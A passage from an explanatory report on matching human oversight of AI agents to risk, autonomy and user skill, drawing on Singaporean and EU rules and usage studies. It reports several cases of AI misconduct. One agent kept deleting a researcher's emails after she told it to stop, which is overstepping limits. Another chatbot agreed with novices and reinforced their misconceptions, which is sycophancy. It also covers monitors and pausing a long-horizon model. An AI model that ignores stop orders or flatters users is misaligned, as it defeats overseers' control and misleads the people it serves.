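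Feng and colleagues think level 1 suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 suits work with many lower-stakes decisions. They are wary of level 5, since small errors can build up over many steps with nobody to correct them. They would consider level 5 in a closed test environment, or where someone has shown that human intervention makes results worse.

An agent's official level can understate its risk. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent that can earn money after a single easy approval is about as risky as a level 5 agent that earns money unaided. The professional testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, so most of those commands would have gone ahead much as they would have at level 5.

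Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level by experiment. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it misses a chosen success rate, a person begins to answer approval requests, then to give advice, and so on until the agent passes. The agent's level depends on how much involvement it needed to pass. This measures how much help an agent needs to finish its work, which can differ from how much supervision it needs to be safe. An invoice agent that pays 98% of invoices correctly would meet a 95% threshold without help and be classed as level 5, even if the other 2%, or four invoices a day, were all forgeries.

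### Stakes, reversibility and affordances

Partnership on AI's September 2025 report on detecting failures uses three criteria to assess how much harm an agent could do, something the user's role doesn't show. Stakes are how serious a failure could be. They are high for work with sensitive personal data and low for scheduling. Reversibility is how easily someone can correct the failure. Affordances are what the agent's design lets it do. An agent that chooses and combines tools as it goes, plans at length and remembers earlier sessions has wide affordances, while one with a fixed set of tools and a fixed workflow has narrow ones.

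Stakes and reversibility determine how large a loss could be, and affordances affect how many ways the agent could cause it. The invoice agent's stakes are high and some of its payments are irreversible, whatever its design. Its five fixed tools make its possible failures fairly easy to list. If the company also gives it a web browser and a permanent memory, a forged email that it reads on Monday could affect a payment on Thursday, when the clerk is no longer looking for a connection.

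Dayos, a software company based in Singapore, used similar criteria for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. According to a case study in IMDA's framework, Dayos scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles the lowest-risk tier, about 60% of requests, with no engineer involved, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, such as corrections to how two systems exchange data, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and the release of new software.

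The last of Dayos's questions is a useful addition, because an approval gate does little good if no reviewer could keep up. But Dayos's lowest tier includes password resets, which it treats as fully reversible. If an impostor requests the reset, the company can change the password again but can't recover the files the impostor has copied. The person who requests the reset also confirms that the agent did the right thing, so confirmation doesn't protect against impostors unless the system checks identity in some other way. The case study reports a saving of 121,000 dollars a year in licence fees but no error rates, so it is evidence that tiers are practical, but not that these tiers are safe.

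### Combining the two dimensions

The table gives one system for each combination of risk and autonomy. The delays are rough judgements about what each kind of work can tolerate.

| Risk | Autonomy | System | Suitable oversight | Acceptable delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | An assistant that drafts emails and summarises internal meetings | The user reads the text before using it | The reading time, with no separate approval |
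| Low | High | An agent that monitors the health of computer systems | Read-only access, a log and occasional audits | None |
| High | Low | Bank of Singapore's agents, which draft memos on the sources of clients' wealth | Narrow tasks that start only on a set trigger, with staff checking the evidence and the final memo | Hours or days |
| High | High | A payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company | Limits set before each run, an automatic check of every action, and a permanent log | The time to authorise each monthly run, then a fraction of a second per action |

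With low autonomy, much of the oversight is already part of the job, because somebody has to read the email or memo before using it. With high autonomy and high risk, the company needs to do most of the oversight work before the agent starts. IMDA describes how Terminal 3's human resources director gives the payroll agent a digital authorisation for one monthly cycle. The authorisation specifies which employee records the agent may use, the rules for expense claims, and the most it may transfer, which is the total of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware then blocks any action outside those limits. If base salaries came to 400,000 euros and the margin were 5%, the agent could transfer no more than 420,000 euros that month. The ceiling wouldn't stop the agent from paying one person's salary to another, so the company would still need to check each payment automatically against its employee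 records.

A similar agent may need very different oversight once strangers can reach it. Stability Solutions, another company in IMDA's framework, runs 26 internal agents around the clock with wide access to company information. When it built its first agent for the public, it gave that agent a separate, restricted set of data and had employees vet outsiders' messages before the agent read them, so every outside question waits for an employee. Stability expects to drop the vetting as the agent becomes more reliable. Better behaviour in ordinary conversations would be weak grounds for dropping it, though, because a public agent will always attract people trying to trick it.

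Matching oversight to risk and autonomy can also shorten the wait for approval to launch an agent. IMDA reports that the drug company MSD sorts agents into five levels and puts those at the lower levels through a quick review. MSD allows agents at the highest levels only once software can enforce its policies while they run.

### When waiting is dangerous

High risk usually justifies a longer delay, but in some work the delay itself causes harm. Singapore's central bank and its banking association set up a taskforce in response to how quickly advanced AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems (MAS and ABS, 2026). A defending agent that has to wait for approval may lose to an attacker that doesn't. Anthropic also found agents responding to fire emergencies, where delay is harmful too.

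Suppose an AI agent detects what may be an intruder copying customer records from an office computer. A real attack would do 2,000 euros of harm a minute, and the security team takes ten minutes to answer a request, so waiting for approval would cost 20,000 euros. Disconnecting the computer on a false alarm would cost 50 euros in lost work. The agent should therefore disconnect it at once if the probability of a real attack is above about 0.25%. Shutting down the company's payment system on a false alarm might cost 30,000 euros, so by the same calculation the probability would have to be above 60%.

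The company could therefore authorise a few small, temporary actions in advance, such as disconnecting one computer or suspending one login for 30 minutes. The agent would take the action and alert the security team, who would decide whether to extend it. Erasing a computer or shutting down the payment system would still need approval. The agent would have high autonomy only over a narrow set of reversible actions.

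IMDA recommends denying an action by default when nobody is available to approve it. That is sensible for a payment, which can usually wait. During an attack, however, refusing to act leaves the intruder connected, so the company has to decide beforehand, for each action, whether acting wrongly or failing to act would be worse. An attacker could also fake signs of a break-in to make the agent disconnect the company's own staff. A cap on how many computers the agent may disconnect without approval would limit that damage, but if a real attack spread faster than the cap allowed, the agent would have to wait for a person to approve further disconnections.

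### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires oversight of a high-risk system to be proportionate to its risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation using it to carry out, or do both.

The system must enable the people overseeing it to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. They must be able to disregard or reverse the output and to interrupt the system. Article 14 thus requires both observability and controllability, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. Remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, is an exception. Two people must separately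 confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum.

The high-risk obligations apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of products already covered by EU safety law. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. An agent's classification depends mainly on its purpose. A simple program that ranks job applicants for a recruiter falls within the listed areas, but an agent that pays supplier invoices probably doesn't, even if it moves a million euros a night without human supervision. Autonomy affects how much oversight a high-risk system needs, but it doesn't by itself make a system high-risk.

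### Singapore's guidance

Singapore uses nearly the same test. Its Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) told parliament that controls should be proportionate to a system's risks and level of autonomy. But IMDA's framework is voluntary. Sylvia Lim, a member of parliament, asked what would lead the government to turn it into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors (MDDI, 2026).

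Under the framework, an organisation should decide whether a job is suitable for an agent, limit the agent's access, and then set checkpoints where a person must approve its actions. IMDA suggests checkpoints for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has asked to approve. The checkpoint for unusual behaviour can catch problems that a fixed list of actions would miss. One of IMDA's examples is an agent that selects a delivery route twice as long as the median. The invoice company could stop any payment more than twice the supplier's usual amount, even if the supplier is approved and the bank details haven't changed.

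The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank, published a more detailed proposal for finance on 3 July 2026, called "Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime" (SAFR). MAS developed it with financial institutions and technology companies, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). SAFR responds to agents that work "at a speed beyond practical human intervention" (Rajah & Tann Asia, *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*).

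SAFR checks each action after the agent has chosen it and before it takes effect. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* describes four components. One confirms the agent's identity and authority, another stores the rules that apply to it, a third checks each action against those rules, and an audit log records every decision. The result is one of four outcomes, which the invoice company might use as follows:

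- execute automatically, for an ordinary payment to an approved supplier
- proceed but flag for review, for a payment slightly above the supplier's usual amount
- pause for a person's approval, for a payment to changed bank details
- deny, for a payment to a supplier the company has banned

The same agent can therefore have high autonomy for one payment and none for the next, so only doubtful payments wait for a person to review them. The weakness is that somebody has to write the rules and keep them current. The agent would automatically pay a forged invoice that satisfied every rule.

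SAFR isn't binding, even though MAS published it. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. MAS set out its supervisory expectations on 7 October 2026, in guidelines that cover every financial institution and all forms of AI. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that institutions must consider both the consequences of poor performance and how much autonomy they have given the AI. Basic policies are enough for uses such as proofreading emails, while decisions about credit or insurance need much stronger controls. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance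 is needed for AI agents.

| Text | Applies to | Main unit of assessment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14, EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Each system and its intended use | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| IMDA's framework | Organisations that deploy agents | Each use of an agent | Voluntary |
| SAFR | Agents in finance | Each action before it takes effect | Non-binding proposal |
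| MAS guidelines | All financial institutions | Each use of AI | Supervisory expectations, phased in from October 2027 to October 2028 |

### What a million tool calls show

Many agents already had some oversight before any of these texts took effect. Anthropic examined 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls made through its public API in late 2025 and early 2026. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls in this sample alone. The 0.8% figure would also be a poor estimate for the invoice agent, which moves money in a fifth of its actions.

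The rate of human involvement is lower in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest (87%), which may be partly because a long series of steps is difficult to approve. Anthropic suggests that complex tasks may also come more often from experienced users, who tend to give agents more independence, but it couldn't test this because the data don't show how experienced these users were.

A model estimated all these figures from the text surrounding each call. Anthropic checked some of the estimates by hand and found that the model was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involvement, but that it sometimes detected involvement where there was none. For example, a human-written message that the agent was only moderating could mislead it. The true level of human involvement is therefore probably lower than 73%. However, a customer might review an agent's work later, in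 a system that Anthropic can't see.

The model also couldn't reliably tell real actions from tests. The group with the highest average risk score, 6.0, consisted of attempts to steal access keys through hidden backdoors, and Anthropic believes many such calls were security evaluations. The scores are useful for comparing groups, but a score of 6 doesn't correspond to any particular probability or amount of harm.

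Rating calls one at a time misses harm that arises only when several calls combine, like the leak of raw invoice rows to the auditor. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. Suppose one agent edits a file 1,000 times while a programmer watches, and another makes a single unsupervised bank transfer. Then 99.9% of the calls involve a person, but only half of the agents do. Software engineering, where people can test the results fairly easily, accounted for nearly half of the sample.

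Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes, and should instead ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it sells agents that work faster with fewer approvals. The evidence on approval fatigue supports not requiring approval for every action. Whether people can intervene is harder to assess, because counting the tool calls that have a human recorded as involved doesn't show whether that human could have stopped anything.

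### OpenAI's pause of a long-horizon model

A developer can decide that a model has more autonomy than its overseers can handle. In 2026, OpenAI paused use of a long-horizon model, one designed to work on a task for a long time without help. It later resumed use with a monitor that reads the model's whole sequence of steps and can halt a session.

A pause stops all work, including harmless work, while a monitor delays only the sessions it flags. If people ran 1,000 sessions a day and the monitor halted ten of them for 15 minutes each, they would lose two and a half hours in total, whereas each day of a pause would stop all 1,000. A pause makes sense while the developer can't tell dangerous sessions from the others, but it becomes much harder to justify once the developer can.

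The case also supports the claim that autonomy is a design decision, since OpenAI could let the model keep working for long periods and change the oversight around it. Most companies lack OpenAI's advantage of controlling both the model and the monitor. IMDA warns that an organisation using another company's agent may have limited visibility and control. Such an organisation can still pause the agent, but it may have to wait for the supplier to build a better monitor.

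### When the tiers go out of date

A company might put its invoice agent in a low-risk tier because the agent only prepares payments for a clerk to send. If someone later connects the agent to the bank so it can send payments itself, the agent will keep its old level of oversight unless the company reassesses it. Gardhouse and colleagues make this objection to the AI Act as a whole, arguing that it assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. That assumption is weak for agents that adapt and use outside tools.

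The same agent can pose a different risk in a new setting. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. With better models and oversight tools, including a second agent acting as chief executive, it performed much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system was then used at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than 1,000 dollars, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The sums were trivial, but a tier based on the results in Anthropic's offices would have been wrong for the newspaper.

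The usual response is to reassess an agent whenever something important changes. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to reapply, with a quicker review for minor updates. IMDA likewise advises organisations to define what triggers a review, because a small change to one agent can affect others connected to it. For the invoice agent, the triggers could include a new tool, a new model version, a higher payment limit and a new source of documents.

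Reassessment takes time as well. Collecting 4,000 correct payments takes the company 20 working days, so monthly model updates from its supplier would keep the agent on probation nearly all the time. The company could instead run each new version on 4,000 old invoices in a sandbox. At 40 seconds each, that would take about 44 hours, or four and a half with ten copies running at once. This would be a good test for errors the company has seen before, but a much weaker one for new kinds of forgery.

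Triggers also work only if someone notices the change. A supplier may update its model without telling customers, or an agent may find a password that gives it access nobody intended. IMDA reports that MSD reduces this problem by confining agents built into other companies' software to that software by default, because nobody may have tested what they do across several systems. The invoice company could also give each tier an expiry date, so that the agent loses its permission to pay without approval after three months unless someone renews it. If nobody does, the clerk must approve payments until the company has reviewed the agent.

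## Oversight for users with different skills

When an invoice agent is no longer allowed to make payments on its own, a person goes back to deciding which payments to make. This protects the company only if that person can tell a good payment from a bad one. The people who now supervise agents range from professional programmers to trainees who have never typed a command.

### Three kinds of skill

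Technical skill is knowing how computer systems work, including what a command will do. Subject knowledge is understanding the work the agent does, which for the invoice agent means accounting and the company's suppliers. Experience with the tool is knowing how a particular agent tends to behave.

People often have one of these skills without the others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives the example of a senior engineer who is a beginner when asking a first question about the programming language Rust. An accountant who has never used Python may still know exactly which rules a Python script must enforce when it reconciles the accounts, and notice the case it gets wrong.

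Suppose someone asks an agent to free up space on a company's server, and the agent proposes to delete a database table with the command "DROP TABLE invoices_2019". The table below shows what three people could judge from three versions of the agent's request.

| | Raw command | Plain statement: "This permanently deletes 1,842 invoices from 2019. There is no backup." | Preview: sample rows, and the programs that use the table |
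|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows that the whole table will go, but not whether the company needs it | Learns that there is no backup, and can make one | Sees that a year-end report would stop working |
| Accountant | Can guess only that it has something to do with invoices | Knows whether the company must still keep these records for the tax authorities | Recognises a supplier with an open dispute |
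| First-time user | Can't judge it | Understands that the loss is permanent, but not whether it matters | May recognise a name, but still can't tell whether the company needs the rows |

The developer and the accountant could each find a good reason to refuse that the other would miss. The first-time user can't decide from any of the three displays, so the screen could help him most by letting him ask the developer or the accountant. Experience with the agent also helps, because someone who has seen it delete too much during earlier clean-ups would check whether this table had anything to do with the request.

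### What people do as they get used to an agent

In its February 2026 data, Anthropic found that users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often as they gain experience with Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

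Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but even experienced users did not intervene in about 91% of turns. The Decoder wrote of the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

There are other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the change may only reflect users eventually changing that setting. The approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the data on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. People who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching that point.

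The number of interruptions is also hard to interpret without knowing what they achieved. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions can therefore become less frequent because the agent is better, or more frequent because the supervisor is more skilled or the task is harder.

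Anthropic warns that the shift towards watching may be slower, or take a different form, outside software. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but an accountant checking how the agent treated a disputed invoice may have to do the accounting herself.

### Why subject knowledge matters more than occupation

Anthropic's June 2026 study of subject knowledge covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale, from novice to expert. The rating was based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked the agent to verify, and whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user.

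A model also judged whether each session achieved what the user wanted. "Verified success" also required hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved work that matched the request or explicit confirmation from the user. A session "hit trouble" if it showed clear evidence of a problem, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate to expert users |
|---|---|---|
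| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement occurs between the novice and intermediate levels. If the relationship is causal, a company would gain more by teaching its trainees the basics of accounts payable than by turning its competent clerks into specialists.

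Occupation made much less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Managers did slightly better than the software group, but Anthropic notes that managers may just be more likely to tell the agent when they have what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success. The small gap makes sense because people made, on average, about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it), so knowing what a correct result looks like mattered more than knowing how to write the code.

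These are correlations between ratings that a model produced. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation, which removes some of the obvious alternative explanations. But the expertise and success ratings come from the same transcripts, so the same evidence can affect both. A user who asks the agent to run tests looks more expert, and passing tests also count as evidence of success. A user whose session is going well is also less likely to look confused.

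A session can also count as a verified success when the agent caused harm along the way, for example by copying a password into a public folder while building the report an accountant wanted. The study doesn't measure how often users at each skill level would have noticed such harm.

Experts may have more to check than novices. A typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. At 240 words a minute, the novice would need two and a half minutes to read the output, and the expert would need more than 13.

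### Whether experts catch more errors

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals at a large technology company the same agent and 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave their jobs. The instructions stated that the data didn't record who had left, so the participants had to construct a substitute. The researchers already knew that the agent tended to do this badly. For example, it would label people as likely to leave because they worked long hours, then "predict" who would leave from their working hours. The resulting accuracy of 90% or more is meaningless, because the model only recovers the rule the agent used to make the labels.

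Fifteen people finished with a working model. This flaw appeared in the models of seven of the nine novices (78%) and four of the six experts (67%), and none of those 11 people noticed it. If one more expert had missed the flaw, the experts would have had the higher rate, so the difference between the groups is no evidence that expertise helps. Still, the only two people in the study who recognised the problem or deliberately avoided it were data scientists.

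Expertise made a clearer difference to whether people understood what the agent had built. Experts averaged 51% on questions about their own model and its data, while novices averaged 22%. But expertise only helped people who used it to question the agent. Three of the eight experts scored zero, including one who had handed the whole job to three subagents (agents that work for the main agent), ignored their intermediate reasoning and run out of time before he could review the result.

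Inspecting the work took time, and the participants who understood their work best had completed an average of 30% of the required notebook, compared with 76% for the others. One designer pasted in the task description, sent only two prompts and finished the whole notebook, but could answer none of the questions about it. Ma and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for larger studies because the 20 participants all came from one company and rated their own expertise.

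Experts can also reject good advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with novices who had never tutored. Both groups made teaching decisions with advice from an AI system. The novices usually followed the advice, so they made more mistakes than the tutors when it was wrong. But the advice was right often enough that the novices were more accurate overall, because the tutors sometimes rejected correct suggestions.

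Overall accuracy is a poor guide to who should supervise an agent, because it gives every mistake the same weight. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that rates teaching videos, and found that experts caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. As a rough comparison, a specialist with those rates who checked 1,000 payments, ten of them wrong, would stop about four of the wrong ones and hold up 99 correct ones. She would make about 105 mistakes, while a novice who approved everything would make only ten. But if each false alarm costs 20 euros to sort out, her 99 would cost 1,980 euros, and she would still be the better supervisor if each wrong payment loses more than about 450 euros.

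Experts can become novices when they work just outside their own field. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experts relied too much on AI in this situation, as when an experienced developer used an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. This may be more dangerous than a beginner's inexperience, because the developer is used to being right about code and has less reason to ask for help.

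Novices often try to make up for what they don't know by asking the agent. In the study by Ma and colleagues, one novice had agents criticise each other's work and another asked whether the result met all the requirements. Both completed the task, but neither learned of the flaw. An agent that tends to agree with its user is an even worse check. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave novices working on a complex problem a chatbot that was either very or only slightly agreeable. The more agreeable chatbot reinforced their misconceptions and the other reduced them, but most participants didn't notice the difference. The experiment had no expert group, so it doesn't show that novices are more easily misled than experts.

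There is less evidence on how quickly each group reacts. *MX-AI* (Chatzistefanidis, Leone et al., 2025) compared beginners, experts and a group of AI agents at changing the settings of a mobile phone network. Experts started the right action sooner than beginners, and the agents' median time, in the low teens of seconds, was competitive with the experts' times. But the paper plots the human times without giving the exact figures or the number of participants. It also timed people doing the job by hand, so the results don't show how quickly a beginner would notice an agent's mistake and stop the agent.

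### What each group needs

The table applies these findings to the company with the 2019 invoices. Nobody has tested this combination of settings as a whole.

| | First-time user | Accountant | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default permission | The agent can read and draft, but can't delete anything permanently | She can approve changes to financial records, but not to the structure of the database | The agent works freely on test copies and needs approval for live systems |
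| Wording of requests | The consequence in one sentence | The consequence, with sums, dates and suppliers | The exact command next to the consequence |
| Further detail | An example of what would change | The invoices and the documents behind them | Logs, backups and the programs that use the data |
| Undo | One button, with a clear deadline | A way to restore a chosen record | Backups and version history |
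| Whom to ask | The accountant or the developer, depending on the question | The developer | The person responsible for the data |

To describe actions plainly in his study of people without software backgrounds, Yan sorted them by four consequences that anyone can recognise: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. He also built software that uses a model to label an agent's tools in a similar way. On 100 tools he hadn't used in development, the model agreed with human reviewers about the main type of action 90% of the time. The set deliberately included difficult cases, so the model might do better on ordinary tools. But a screen that described a deletion as a harmless search would be worse for a novice than a raw command, which at least looks risky.

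The model reads only a tool's name, description and list of inputs, so it can determine that a tool can delete records, but not that a particular request would delete 1,842 invoices. To show that, the software has to check the table itself, which takes a little longer. The exact command should also be accessible from the plain statement, so that a developer can compare the two.

First-time users shouldn't have to write their own safety rules. Yan's participants who did so blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, a smaller share than people who approved each action or had an automated reviewer. Their rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but including the time spent setting them, participants didn't reliably save time.

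Technically skilled users still need enforced limits. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. She knew more about such systems than almost any user, yet only denying the agent permission to delete messages would have prevented this.

Undo is useful to everyone. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, software practitioners said they cared about whether they could reverse an action and work out afterwards what had happened, as well as whether the action matched what they wanted. Users with different skills need different ways to undo an action. A developer can restore a table from a backup with a command, while a first-time user needs a button and a warning that the button will stop working after 30 days.

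### Passing a decision to someone qualified

Most approval requests offer only yes or no, so a user who can't judge the action has to guess. One designer in the study by Ma and colleagues said, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." A third button, "ask someone else", would have let her answer without guessing.

The request has to reach a person with the right skill. The accountant can judge whether the company must keep its 2019 invoices, and the developer can check whether a program still uses them. Faas and colleagues also distinguish subject experts from oversight experts, whom an organisation trains to detect failures by AI. An oversight expert may know that agents tend to delete too much during clean-ups but know nothing about tax records, so a large company might want both kinds of expert.

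Referral can easily overload the experts. If 50 employees each refer two requests a day to the same expert, and each request takes three minutes to answer, the expert spends five hours a day on referrals. The employees also have to wait, and the expert may start approving requests less carefully. If the company limits referrals to permanent or expensive actions, and those make up one request in ten, the expert's work falls to half an hour a day. Users decide the other requests themselves, and these should be actions they can undo, so that a wrong guess does little damage.

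### The case against protecting people from themselves

Protective defaults can be patronising to capable people and slow them down. Suppose a company requires a ten-second confirmation before anyone deletes a table. A trainee who deletes one table a month will hardly notice the delay. A developer who deletes 30 temporary tables a day needs the protection less, but loses five minutes a day to it. She also soon learns to confirm without reading, which makes her less careful when she is about to delete the wrong table.

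The company could avoid this by basing the confirmation on the table instead of the person. Anyone could delete a temporary table without confirming, but everyone, including the developer, would have to confirm before deleting a table of real invoices. The company could also keep deleted tables in a holding area for 30 days. This takes storage space, but it interrupts nobody and doesn't require deciding who counts as a novice. The experts who understood nothing about their own models are a good reason to give experts the same protection.

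The objection is harder to answer when a default stops someone from doing work she understands. An accountant may know better than any developer that a supplier record is wrong. If the system classes her as non-technical and won't let her agent correct the record, the error stays because of the restriction. She needs a quick way to get permission, and the company needs to limit that permission to supplier records, since her knowledge of suppliers is no reason to let her agent restructure the database.

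On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode, which prompts users less often, would become the default from the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Many more people who don't write software would then start with a monitor that checks the agent's actions for them. This should suit first-time users in one respect, because the monitor's checks don't depend on the user's technical skill.

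However, Anthropic's published figures are for Claude Code, and it didn't report how its professional testers' results varied with skill. The figures are therefore weak evidence about a first-time user whose agent is answering email. The new default also changes how people learn to oversee an agent. In the February data, new users mostly approved actions one at a time and gradually moved towards interrupting. People who start in auto mode skip the stage of approving each action, and nobody has shown whether they learn to interrupt sooner or just watch less.

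### Interfaces that adapt to the user

An agent could instead work out how skilled its user is and adjust what it shows. Ma and colleagues propose this but haven't tested it. They base the idea on their study, in which experts broke the problem into parts, set the method and questioned the results more often than novices did. An agent that detected none of this behavior could work in smaller steps, point out a decision the user was skipping, or suggest a question that an expert would ask.

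The danger is that the agent misjudges a user's skill. Even a fairly accurate system can give many novices the expert interface. Suppose a company has 80 novices and 20 experts, and its system classifies 85% of each group correctly. It labels 17 experts and 12 novices as experts, so 41% of the 29 people who get the expert interface are novices.

Giving a novice the expert interface is also a more serious error than giving an expert the novice one. The expert loses some time and may get annoyed, but the novice may approve a one-line command that deletes 1,842 invoices. An adaptive system should therefore add explanations readily but be cautious about removing protections. It could change the wording based on a guess about the user's skill, and leave permissions alone until a person changes them.

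Asking users to rate themselves doesn't solve the problem. Ma and colleagues asked participants beforehand how closely they usually involve themselves in work with AI, then compared their answers with what they did. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had claimed, and none was more involved. The unfamiliar task may explain part of the gap, but a company that asked users to tick a box marked "I will review changes carefully" would still learn little about how carefully they would review them.

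Skill also changes with the task, so a fixed label for each user will often be wrong. An engineer labeled an expert would still be treated as one when working in Rust, even if she is a beginner at it. It would be safer for the agent to respond to what the user is doing now. An expert who has approved 20 changes without opening any of them needs the same reminder to review them as a novice would.

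### What administrators should decide

An administrator, who manages the software for an organisation, should make many of these choices because individual users rarely have good options. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 research systems and five commercial agents, found that the commercial agents mostly offer constant permission requests or an AI guardrail, which users can't always control. An administrator can provide a middle option by setting a few firm limits, so that a trainee never has to decide whether her agent may delete financial records.

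Slack's *Governance and trust*, a guide for companies that build agents for its workplace messaging service, describes the needs of several groups. Administrators need to know what data an agent uses and control which abilities it has. Compliance teams need records they can audit, and end users need to see what is happening and be able to pause or undo it. The guide recommends starting with narrow permissions and widening them gradually.

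Slack's suggested way of widening them is less convincing. When an agent asks whether it may do something new, the user can choose "Always allow", "Allow once" or "Deny". After "Always allow", the agent stops asking, so a first-time user who is tired of the question can grant a permanent permission with one click before she knows what it covers. An administrator could limit the button to actions that are easy to undo, and make each permission expire after a month.

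Anthropic lets administrators of Claude Code set the mode in which everyone starts, switch auto mode off, and add rules that block an action even if a user asks for it. Garner Health used these settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. A central setting saves employees from choosing one themselves, but an administrator's mistake then affects all of them. One setting also can't suit everyone equally well, so the administrator should enforce the few limits that protect other people, such as those on live databases and private records, and leave matters of taste to the user.

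### Duties under the EU's AI Act

Two articles of the EU's AI Act deal with the skills of people who use AI. The first is Article 4, on AI literacy. Its original wording, which has applied since February 2025, requires companies that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff, and others who operate the systems for them, know enough about AI. Companies must take into account each person's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, as well as the setting in which the system is used, so giving developers, accountants and trainees the same online course would probably not be enough.

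The original Article 4 isn't limited to high-risk systems, so it covers the invoice agent. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing that duty with a requirement that the Commission and member states encourage AI literacy. Amendments to the Act took effect in July 2026, so a company should check the current text before relying on the original.

Article 26 is stricter but, like Article 14, applies only to high-risk systems. An organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight of it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The organisation must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions.

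The article doesn't specify which kind of skill makes someone competent. A developer of a program that ranks job applicants may know how it produces its scores but not recognise an unfair one, while an experienced recruiter may recognise it at once. The recruiter would still not meet the article's requirements if her manager expected her to accept every ranking, because she would be competent but lack authority.
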